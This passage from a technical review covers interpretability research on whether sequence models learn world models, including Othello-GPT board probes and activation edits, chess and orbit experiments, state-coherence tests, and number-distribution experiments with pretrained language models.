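The reduction in loss looks modest after longer training. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Final perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, was 11.07 for models first trained on bracket languages or formal logical proofs and 11.18 for models without that first stage, a difference of about 0.01 nats per token. Scores on grammatical judgements were also close. The models differed more on 17 tasks such as changing word forms and answering questions about a passage, where the average score was 87% after logic, 80% after brackets and 77% with no first stage. However, Cheng and colleagues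 kept only tasks on which at least one model with a formal first stage had reached 80%, which favours those models.

Even after training on all that text, the logic-trained model still differed internally from the ordinary one, most clearly in its middle layers, and its activations varied along fewer directions. These measurements compare the overall shape of the activations, so they can't show whether the model applies any inference rule it learned from the proofs.

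## Board states inside models trained on Othello and chess moves

A board game has an exact hidden state, like an automaton or a program, and the state is easy to edit. An experimenter can change how a network's activations represent one square, then work out from the rules which moves the network should now predict. Most of this work concerns one network, Othello-GPT, and researchers' interpretation of it has changed with almost every experiment.

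### The first board probes and edits

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. Every trapped disc then changes colour. A game record lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out the colours.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its tokens were the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc, with nothing to indicate which squares are neighbours. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained a network on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. It made illegal predictions 0.02% of the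 time on sequences it had never seen, so memorising games cannot explain its performance.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% on the trained network, only slightly better than the 26.7% on an untrained one. A small nonlinear probe cut the error to 1.7% on the trained network but never got below 25% on an untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear form.

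To test whether the network uses this representation, researchers edited it. Suppose Black opens with C5, which turns the white disc on D5 black. White can then legally play C4, C6 or E6. If an edit changes D5 back to white in the representation, a network that uses the representation should stop predicting C6 as a legal move and start predicting B5, D3 and F5. No real game can reach the edited board, because every Othello move flips at least one disc.

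Li and colleagues made such edits by gradient descent on the activations at the latest move:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activation vector, α sets the step size, and L measures the gap between the board decoded by the probe and the desired board. Later layers could still recover the original board from earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the edit at five successive layers. They counted as errors every illegal move among the network's top predictions and every legal move missing from them. Judged against the edited board, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edits and 2.68 without them. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network therefore uses the information that the probe decodes, and it can apply the rules to some boards unlike any in its training data.

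### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could recover the board almost perfectly from the same network. This overturned the conclusion that the representation is nonlinear. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, rather than black or white. A disc that nobody flips keeps its colour, but its label alternates between "mine" and "yours" as the turn passes.

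The first linear probes failed because a disc's color depends on the product of two variables. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of m and t, but not their product. A nonlinear probe can, so the first study's nonlinear probes could have computed the product themselves.

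Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, retested both labellings against a stricter baseline that is given which player placed each disc and when, but never flips any discs. Comparing a probe with this baseline can show how much of the probe's accuracy requires tracking flips, the part of Othello that is hard to compute.

| Labels and probe | Accuracy in Nanda and colleagues | Accuracy in Garg | Baseline without flips |
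|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty; linear | 75.0% | 74% | 80% |
| Black, white or empty; nonlinear | 98.7% | 89% | 80% |
| Mine, yours or empty; linear | 99.6% | 99% | 81% |

The linear black-and-white probe does worse than a baseline that only records who played where, so its accuracy is no evidence of a board representation. The linear mine-and-yours probe closes 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. Garg's nonlinear probe scored lower than the earlier one, probably because it had far less training data.

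The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer, without gradient descent. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

An experimenter who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network hardly represented the board. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Their example is a neuron that stores the squared distance between two objects. The neuron is nonlinear in distance but linear in its square, which is the quantity Newton's law of gravitation uses. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends on the variable the experimenter has in mind.

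The result also depends on the form of the probe. A standard linear probe uses 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these with one vector for each square, one for each state, and a shared rule for combining them. Their probe reached 99% accuracy with less than 60% as many parameters, and edits based on it also brought errors close to zero. They could calculate the standard probe's directions from the new probe's parameters. The 192 directions may therefore be a by-product of a more structured representation, in which "square D5" and "mine" are separate components.

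### The board as the result of many local rules

Like the transformers that tracked automata, Othello-GPT has too few layers to update its state one step at a time. Nanda and colleagues note that this would take up to 60 layers, one for each move, and the network has eight. It must therefore compute the board another way.

Occupancy is easy to compute from the moves, because a square outside the centre is occupied if and only if its token has appeared. Attention heads in the first layer copy this information to later positions, and a linear probe applied after those heads could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Ownership is harder to compute because later moves can flip a disc. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move has flipped, and that removing this information changed its predictions in roughly the expected way.

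Research on individual neurons suggested how Othello-GPT might work out who owns each disc. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding about one neuron. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is correct if the player who moved already owned D4 and has just trapped the two discs in between. But the neuron's rule does not check who owned D4, so it can be wrong, and other neurons must then correct it. Findings like this led to the "bag of heuristics" reading, in which Othello-GPT adds up the contributions of many rules, each covering a small part of the board and right most of the time, rather than using a general procedure for flipping discs.

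Singh and colleagues looked for such rules by training a decision tree for each neuron. Each tree used a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move to predict how active the neuron would be. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the activity of these neurons with the trees' predictions, but its performance fell sharply when they deleted the neurons instead.

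A more specific test compared two reasons why the same move might be legal. For example, a disc on H3 might trap opposing discs along a diagonal in one game and along a row in another. Singh and colleagues disabled the neurons that the trees linked to one of these patterns. The probability of the move fell by an average of 0.057 when that pattern made it legal and by 0.031 when the other pattern did. The 5- to 10-fold difference reported in their abstract comes from a different measure, which counts how often the probability fell below 1% of its original value and leaves out the central squares. On the remaining 48 squares, this happened in 7.7% of cases for the targeted pattern and 0.76% for the other. The neurons contribute to predictions based on their assigned patterns, but much of the network's prediction remains without them.

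The local-rules account is compatible with the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it, because it describes how the network computes the board and then reads legal moves from it. Singh and colleagues also found evidence that the results of these rules are collected in one place. They removed the two directions that encode a square's state at the end of layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, so there was no second copy that a linear probe could find.

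How Othello-GPT computes the board matters for generalisation. A correct procedure for flipping discs would work on every board, but a collection of approximate rules may fail where their errors do not cancel out. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the very low error rate in the first study, which counted only whether the most probable move was legal. Cao and colleagues did not test whether faulty local rules cause the rise.

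From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. This does not fit easily with a simple account in which the network first computes the board and then the legal moves. Late in the game, most empty squares are more likely to be legal moves, so cruder cues may be enough to predict them. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions as intended in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The network probably uses the board alongside one or more shortcuts, so an accurate board probe does not show that every prediction depends on the board.

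### Other architectures and pretrained models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested whether the result extends beyond one small network. They trained two versions each of GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on Othello, one starting from random weights and the other already pretrained on text. With the full set of more than 20 million random games, every version's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time.

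Pretraining on text usually did not help when models were trained on fewer games. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 chose illegal moves 49.2% of the time when trained from scratch and 74.4% when pretrained. Mistral was an exception, as pretraining lowered its rate from 48.2% to 33.8%. Every model did worse when asked for two moves in succession, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2% even with the full set of games.

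Yuan and Søgaard compared what the models had learned by fitting a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measuring how closely the two then matched. The average cosine similarity was between 69% and 97%, depending on the models and data. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but it is weaker evidence that the models represent the board. Two networks could match because both represent the recent moves, and the study did not use probes to recover the state of each square or edit any activations. These models had also started from random weights and trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, such models still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so they had not learned the rules well.

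The study shows that models with many different architectures can learn to make legal moves, including models pretrained on language. It does not establish that the pretrained models use the kind of board representation found in Othello-GPT.

### Real games and chess

Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 110,000 Othello championship games, in which players try to win, unlike in the random games. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. Editing a square in the network's internal board state could also change a move's probability, even when that square had no bearing on the move's legality. This makes sense because experts consider the whole position when choosing among legal moves.

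The smaller number of games probably explains more of the errors than the players' strategy does. When Yuan and Søgaard trained seven models from scratch on 20,000 games of each kind, all seven chose fewer illegal moves on championship games than on random ones. But a network can predict expert games well even if its model of the board is inconsistent. Cao and colleagues describe one trained on championship games that accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another opening that led to the same board.

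Chess gives a network more to track than Othello because each type of piece moves differently. Li and colleagues took their idea from an earlier study of a language model trained on chess moves. The model's predictions suggested that it tracked the board, but the researchers did not look for the board in its activations. Adam Karvonen looked for it in 2024, in a network trained to predict records of real chess games one character at a time. Linear probes recovered the board, and editing the activations changed the network's moves accordingly.

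Karvonen's network also estimated how skilled the players were. Strong and weak players choose different moves from the same position, so estimating their skill helps to predict the next character. Adding a direction associated with high skill to the network's activations made it win more games. Skill doesn't vary in games between random players, but predicting real games requires a model to infer facts about the players as well as the state of the board.

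### One network trained on two sets of rules

In all these experiments, each network learned one game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on pairs of games, with 20 million random sequences from each. They used four games:

- Classic is ordinary Othello.
- NoMidFlip flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. If a move traps three discs, the middle one keeps its colour.
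- DelFlank starts from a different position, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs instead of flipping them.
- Iago has the same rules as Classic, but its tokens stand for different squares.

Chawla and colleagues scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing uniformly among all moves. Every network scored above 0.98 on each game it had learned.

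The networks did not keep a separate board representation for each game. In the one trained on Classic and DelFlank, the probe directions for the same square and state in the two games had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67. But adding a direction from the Classic probe changed the predictions in a DelFlank game nearly as effectively as adding one from the DelFlank probe. For Classic and Iago, the directions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. Rotating one set to match the other raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. Applying a single rotation to the activations from a Classic game, at any layer except the last, made the network continue it as the equivalent Iago game with near-perfect accuracy.

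Classic and NoMidFlip pose a harder problem, because the same moves can be legal in both games but produce different boards. An ideal predictor should then weight the two games by their probabilities. Suppose Classic has a probability of 0.6 and allows ten moves, while NoMidFlip has a probability of 0.4 and allows eight. A move legal in both should get a probability of 0.6/10 + 0.4/8 = 0.11, and a move legal only in Classic should get 0.06.

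The network mostly used a shared board representation for the two games, and the games' directions differed most at squares where the boards were most likely to disagree. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between games to a small part of the network. The perceptron in layer 4 marks squares where the two boards differ, and one attention head in layer 5 passes this signal on. To test this circuit, they steered it and measured how the network divided probability between moves legal only in Classic and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Classic's share started at 0.48, rose to 0.68 when they steered towards Classic, and fell to 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. Steering a different head in layer 5 had no effect.

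This circuit would be hard to detect from ordinary accuracy figures. Disabling it reduced the total probability the model assigned to legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but it raised the probability assigned to moves that were legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

When a sequence of moves was possible in both games, the network trained on Classic and DelFlank mostly represented the Classic board. On such sequences, a probe for the Classic board was about 99% accurate at layer 5, while a probe for the DelFlank board was only about 67% accurate. Steering the network towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised the second probe's accuracy to 77%. These sequences are rare. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be possible Classic games after ten moves. As prediction theory would lead us to expect, the network had largely dropped a distinction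 that almost never improved its predictions during training.

These experiments mixed only two games at a time, in equal proportions, and used only one network size. Chawla and colleagues caution that real text involves far more sets of rules, which are not explicit.

### How game records differ from text

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the moves and the fixed rules of Othello determine a unique board at every step. An ideal observer therefore always puts all its probability on one board, which is a corner of the simplex. Othello-GPT can show that a network tracks a state its input fully determines, but not that a network represents uncertainty about a state. Text often doesn't fully determine the state it describes. After reading "she put the keys away", a reader knows that the keys have moved but not where they are. MetaOthello introduces some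 uncertainty, but only about which of two games is being played.

An Othello network also gets a large amount of evidence about one small world. In random games, the possible next tokens are exactly the legal moves, so nearly every prediction depends on the board. Even so, the models that Yuan and Søgaard trained from scratch still chose illegal moves 8% to 16% of the time after two million games. A natural-language model reads far more data, but the data describe a great many situations, most of them briefly, and the next word often depends on only a small part of the situation. In a story, for example, the location of the keys may not affect any later word. We therefore can't infer from success on Othello how completely a natural-language model will represent a situation that it reads about only once.

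A short program can label every square of every board for a probe. Even with these perfect labels, researchers began by probing for black and white pieces, when the network instead represented pieces as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. For ordinary text, they would have to choose the variables without such labels.

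## Behavioural tests of whether the learned world model is coherent

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 at every turn contains no information about the board. But if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the model's next move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

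Even when probes accurately recover the state, the model's output may also depend on irrelevant details of how the sequence reached that state. Researchers have therefore designed tests that compare a model's behaviour across many sequences with the rules of the generative process.

### Different routes to the same state

Two sequences that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different states should differ in at least one continuation they allow. Suppose a Connect 4 board has only two columns, with room for two discs in each. The games "1, 2" and "2, 1" produce the same board, so a model should treat them alike from then on. The games "1" and "2" produce different boards, but both columns are still open on each, so the difference only appears in continuations longer than one move. The continuations "1, 1", "1, 2, 1" and "2, 1, 1" are legal after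 "2" but not after "1". A model that always allows both columns would accept all three after either game, and so miss the difference.

Vafa and colleagues turn this into scores. Distinction recall is the share of these revealing continuations that the model accepts after the sequence where they are valid and rejects after the other. Compression precision uses pairs of sequences that reach the same state. A pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both and 0 if the researchers find any difference. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

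One experiment tested transformers trained on directions through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One training set contained shortest routes, another ("noisy") contained routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed, and a third contained random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location found by probe | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
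|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on random walks could tell different states apart, but it often treated two routes to the same state differently. The models trained on shortest routes did poorly on both measures, even though 97% of the routes one of them produced were the shortest possible.

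For the detour test, the researchers randomly replaced some of the model's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. Its training sequences averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly two routes in three would have contained no detour. A single detour was therefore usually enough to make the model fail. The random-walk model still completed 74% of routes when they replaced 75% of turns.

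Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when they could not otherwise explain a route. Some streets on the resulting map ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and others would need flyovers. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the distortion. The model's map shows that its routes are inconsistent with one another, but it does not show that the network stores a distorted map.

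The low scores of the shortest-route models are harder to interpret. Their training did not teach them to assign probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, but the metrics count rejecting such a turn as an error. The random-walk model avoids this problem, but it also had far more training data, with 4.7 billion tokens compared with 120 million for shortest routes. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because training on 1.7 billion tokens of noisy routes brought almost no improvement.

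Compression precision is also strict, since a single token can count as a failure if its probability is just above 1% after one route and just below 1% after another. Later work has raised the score by changing the training objective. Teoh and colleagues' next-vector objective raised it slightly, and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports higher compression precision when models learn to predict several tokens ahead.

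In Othello, the network trained on random games did well on both kinds of test and played almost perfectly despite detours. The network trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours.

### What a model extrapolates from

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al.) introduces the inductive bias probe, which tests which inputs a model treats as alike when it learns something new. Unlike a linear probe, it changes the network's weights.

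One of their sources is a line of five positions. An agent starts at position 1, and each token moves it right (R), moves it left (L) or leaves it in place (–). The sequences "R, R, L" and "R, –, –" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a pretrained network on 100 labelled examples. If the examples include "R, R, L" with the label 1, a network that extrapolates from the agent's position should also predict 1 for "R, –, –". They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. Such a network's predictions should always match for sequences that end at the same position, and match only by chance for sequences that end at different positions.

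Both scores run from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1. On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, while an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello openings, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with random initial weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. After pretraining on 20 million games, the transformer chose legal moves 99.9% of the time, but the board predicted its extrapolations no better than it predicted those of the randomly initialised transformer.

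The pretrained networks tended to group states by their legal next moves. On the five-position line, an agent at position 2, 3 or 4 can make all three moves, but one at position 1 cannot go left and one at position 5 cannot go right. The transformer's score for telling positions apart was 0.63 when the legal moves were the same and 0.71 when they differed. For Othello boards, the scores were 0.46 and 0.63. All five architectures tested showed the same tendency. A network fine-tuned to output the whole Othello board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

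Next-token training rewards grouping boards by their legal moves in the final layer. In random games, two boards with the same legal moves have the same correct next-move prediction, so separating them there does not lower the loss. If the difference matters later, a transformer can attend to the earlier tokens again, as with Hu and colleagues' two-sequence source. If fine-tuning mainly builds on the final-layer vectors, it starts from the layer where training gives the least incentive to keep the full board state. The low scores are therefore compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board in its middle layers and uses it there.

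Other results from the same study suggest that pretraining taught the transformer something about the board. When trained to judge which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the one with random initial weights reached 75.4%. Using 500 examples instead of 100 in the inductive bias probe raised the pretrained transformer's score for telling boards apart from 0.62 to 0.85, but lowered its score for treating the same board alike from 0.70 to 0.58.

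### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

The researchers applied the same idea to physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999 and could also generate long orbits accurately. Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter.

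After fine-tuning the network to predict forces, the researchers searched for a short formula that matched its predictions. They got a different wrong formula from each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. A simple nearest-neighbour method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the task was possible with the available data. The researchers conclude that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks and data.

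Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the experiment presented space and time. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token with a random initial embedding, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. In the trained network, a linear map recovered a bin's location from its embedding with an R² of only 0.86, and it is hard to compute an inverse-square force from such imprecise distances. In a simpler experiment with V bins and D training tokens, the error 1 − R² was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15. Doubling the number of bins would therefore require about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, improvement slowed as the data grew, so scale alone may be an inefficient fix.

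Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise so that the networks learned to tolerate their own errors. When a network's context included 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the context included only two positions, the force score rose to 0.999 and the ellipse scores fell to about 0.9. The longer context gave better predictions. A network can therefore have a coherent model of orbits, in this case Kepler's ellipses, without representing Newton's law.

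The Newtonian result owes a good deal to the restriction. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions has every term in this formula except the acceleration, so it can hardly predict well without computing something equivalent to the force. Liu and colleagues also kept the sun's mass constant and relied on linear probes. Their experiment does not show that the improved networks would extrapolate according to Newton's law after fine-tuning.

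Fine-tuning may itself be an unfair test. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and also fitted a linear probe to the network's activations without changing its weights. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear map from the raw input. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions correlated at only 0.05. Pretraining had covered a range of star masses, but the fine-tuning data contained only one. The network's representations of speed and distance weakened during fine-tuning, but its representation of mass did not.

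Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulation of supernovas, the original networks predicted poorly. A linear probe on the best of them estimated the gas's internal energy with an average error of about 140%. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned the relationship from the new labels.

The replication by Internò and colleagues shows that poor force predictions after fine-tuning don't prove that the original network lacked information about force. But their linear probe is a narrower test than the original. It shows that a simple map can extract the force, not that the network will rely on it when learning a new task. A user who fine-tunes the network would still get bad predictions.

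### Chess games that lead to illegal moves

Average accuracy on ordinary games can hide errors in unusual ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) therefore searches for legal chess games that lead a model to make an illegal move. The paper calls a model sound if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample proves that a model is unsound.

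The attacking program plays White and makes only legal moves, while the model plays Black. For example, if White has two legal moves, and the model gives illegal replies a total probability of 2% after one and 15% after the other, the attacker chooses the second. The model may still reply legally, but the attacker repeats the search every turn, steering the game towards positions the model handles badly. An attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or ends the game when it isn't over.

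Balogh and Jelasity trained transformers with 86 million parameters on six sets of games. They trained some in the usual way, to predict the next token, and others to spread probability evenly over all legal moves, which gives much more direct information about the rules. They then attacked each model in 1,000 games, all starting from openings in that model's training data.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games (next-token training) | Attacks that succeeded (next-token training) | Attacks that succeeded (all-legal-moves training) |
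|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 million with a chess engine | 99.77% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

None of the models was sound. One model's moves were legal 99.86% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would make at least one illegal move in about 10% of 75-move stretches. The attack succeeded in nearly every game against it, so its errors must be concentrated in positions that an opponent can reach deliberately. The errors also included false declarations that the game was over. In a similar attack on this model, 50.2% of games ended with such a declaration and 44.5% with an illegal move.

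Larger training sets made the models more robust. With next-token training, the models trained on many skilled games also seemed much sounder than those trained on random games, which conflicts with the earlier results on taxi routes and Othello. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that these models played strategically strong moves, which kept the games in positions similar to those in their training data. To test this, they began games with random legal moves instead of openings from the training data. After 60 random moves, the success rate of the similar attack on the model trained on human games rose from just under 39% to 86%.

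For the models trained on 10 million random games, training on all legal moves extended the average length of play under the similar attack from about 51 moves to 81. But many of these models failed abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum in training. Balogh and Jelasity infer that these models do not use a representation of the board that is independent of sequence length. Another possible explanation is that GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence, and training would not have updated the vectors for later positions. The researchers also trained 24 models with the LLaMA architecture, which encodes position differently. Some could still make legal moves beyond 150 moves, but the attacks were at least as successful overall as they were against the GPT-2 models.

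The results also cast doubt on whether models use the board state that probes decode. When Balogh and Jelasity trained models to predict the board along with the next move, linear probes recovered the board almost perfectly, but the attacks succeeded about as often as before. They also chose White's moves to increase the probe's errors. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, 86% of the illegal moves that followed were illegal even on the board that the probe decoded. In those cases, the model did not use information in its activations that was sufficient to reject the move.

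These probes read only the last layer, where a model may already have used its board representation to choose a move. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier Othello and chess experiments, in which editing the board representation in other layers changed the predicted moves. But it shows that a nearly perfect board probe does not guarantee legal play.

### The same tests on pretrained language models

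Vafa and colleagues also applied their state-equivalence tests to eight models pretrained on natural language, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1" followed by "B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "C is in seat 3" followed by "A is in seat 1", so a consistent model should accept the same further statements after either pair. When the clues allow several arrangements, the state is the set of all of them, so the puzzles involve uncertainty that an Othello board does not.

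GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression precision was only 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. Across all eight models, compression precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 and distinction recall from 0.18 to 0.57. These 2024 results show that a pretrained model could solve a puzzle and still judge equivalent sets of clues inconsistently. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores don't measure current systems.

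In 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a small version of the orbit experiment. These models could not be fine-tuned, so the examples went in the prompt. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for its size at the others. It described the planet's orbit but did not identify the unknown quantity as a force. The masses are constant within one solar system, so a model that tried an inverse-square law would have had to fit only one number. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them did not match Newton's law.

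Newton's law almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, so the experiment tested whether they would recognise that the law applied to unlabelled numbers, not whether they had learned it. The experiment covered only five solar systems. The chess attacks provide no evidence about pretrained language models, because Balogh and Jelasity trained all their networks from scratch on chess.

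## Pretrained language models reading synthetic sequences

Researchers can test a pretrained language model on a known process without further training. They put a sequence from the process in the prompt and compare the model's forecasts and activations with what an ideal observer would compute. The model has to work out the process from the prompt alone. As in the toy experiments, researchers can calculate the right answer exactly, but the model was trained on human text.

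The prompts are still artificial, which limits the conclusions. If a model infers the average of 500 random numbers, we learn that it can do this kind of inference when the prompt contains nothing else to predict, but not which hidden variables it tracks when it reads a newspaper article.

### Estimating a mean and a spread from random numbers

*Density Estimation with LLMs* (Liu, Boullé et al., 2024) prompted LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral with up to 200 random two-digit numbers. The models' forecasts for the next number gradually approached the distribution that produced the numbers. The researchers closely imitated LLaMA-2's forecasts with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each number seen so far and adds up the bumps. They fitted only the bumps' width and shape. This method never calculates a mean or a spread, so good forecasts alone don't show that a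 model represents either.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B numbers drawn from a normal distribution and examined its activations. The model has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely matched the true distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve. When they varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 and kept the mean at 500, the activations traced another curve at right angles to the first, so together the mean and standard deviation form a curved surface. Other Llama models and models from the LFM and OLMo families showed similar shapes.

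Linear probes could tell nine means apart with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. But a probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked only on nearby pairs, and its accuracy fell as the means moved further from those values. If the model had stored the mean along a single direction, the same probe should have worked on the other pairs too.

As with Mess3, every belief here gives a different forecast for the next token, so the surface may represent only the model's forecasts.

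Sarfati and colleagues also switched the source from N(300, 100) to N(700, 100) after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's forecast soon reached 700, while the spread first widened and then took about 300 tokens to settle back to 100. For comparison, they calculated the forecasts of an observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one unchanging normal distribution. After n₁ numbers from the first source and n₂ from the second, that observer's forecast has a spread of about

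√(100² + 400² × n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)²)

After 300 numbers from the new source, the observer would still expect a mean of 392 and a spread of 196. The model adapted much faster, which is reasonable because an observer who allowed for a change of source would also give less weight to old numbers. When the source alternated every 1,000 numbers, the model adapted faster at later switches, which suggests that it had also picked up the alternation.

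### Whether the curvature contradicts the linear toy results

Sarfati and colleagues tried to steer the model's forecast from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. They computed the average last-layer activations for N(300, 100) and N(700, 100) and moved halfway along the straight line between them. The mean shifted, but the spread grew far beyond 100. When they instead followed the curve through the average activations for intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100. They conclude that purely linear accounts of a model's representations are often inadequate.

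In the toy experiments, however, a linear map recovered the belief simplex. Both findings can be right, because the toy probes looked for probabilities while Sarfati and colleagues looked for the mean. If a model linearly stores a probability for each of nine possible means, certainty about any one mean is a corner of a simplex, and no three corners lie on a straight line. A confident belief therefore follows a bent path from corner to corner as the true mean goes from 300 to 700. The direction from the 300 corner to the 350 corner also carries no information about whether the mean is 600 or 650, so probes would transfer poorly between distant pairs of means.

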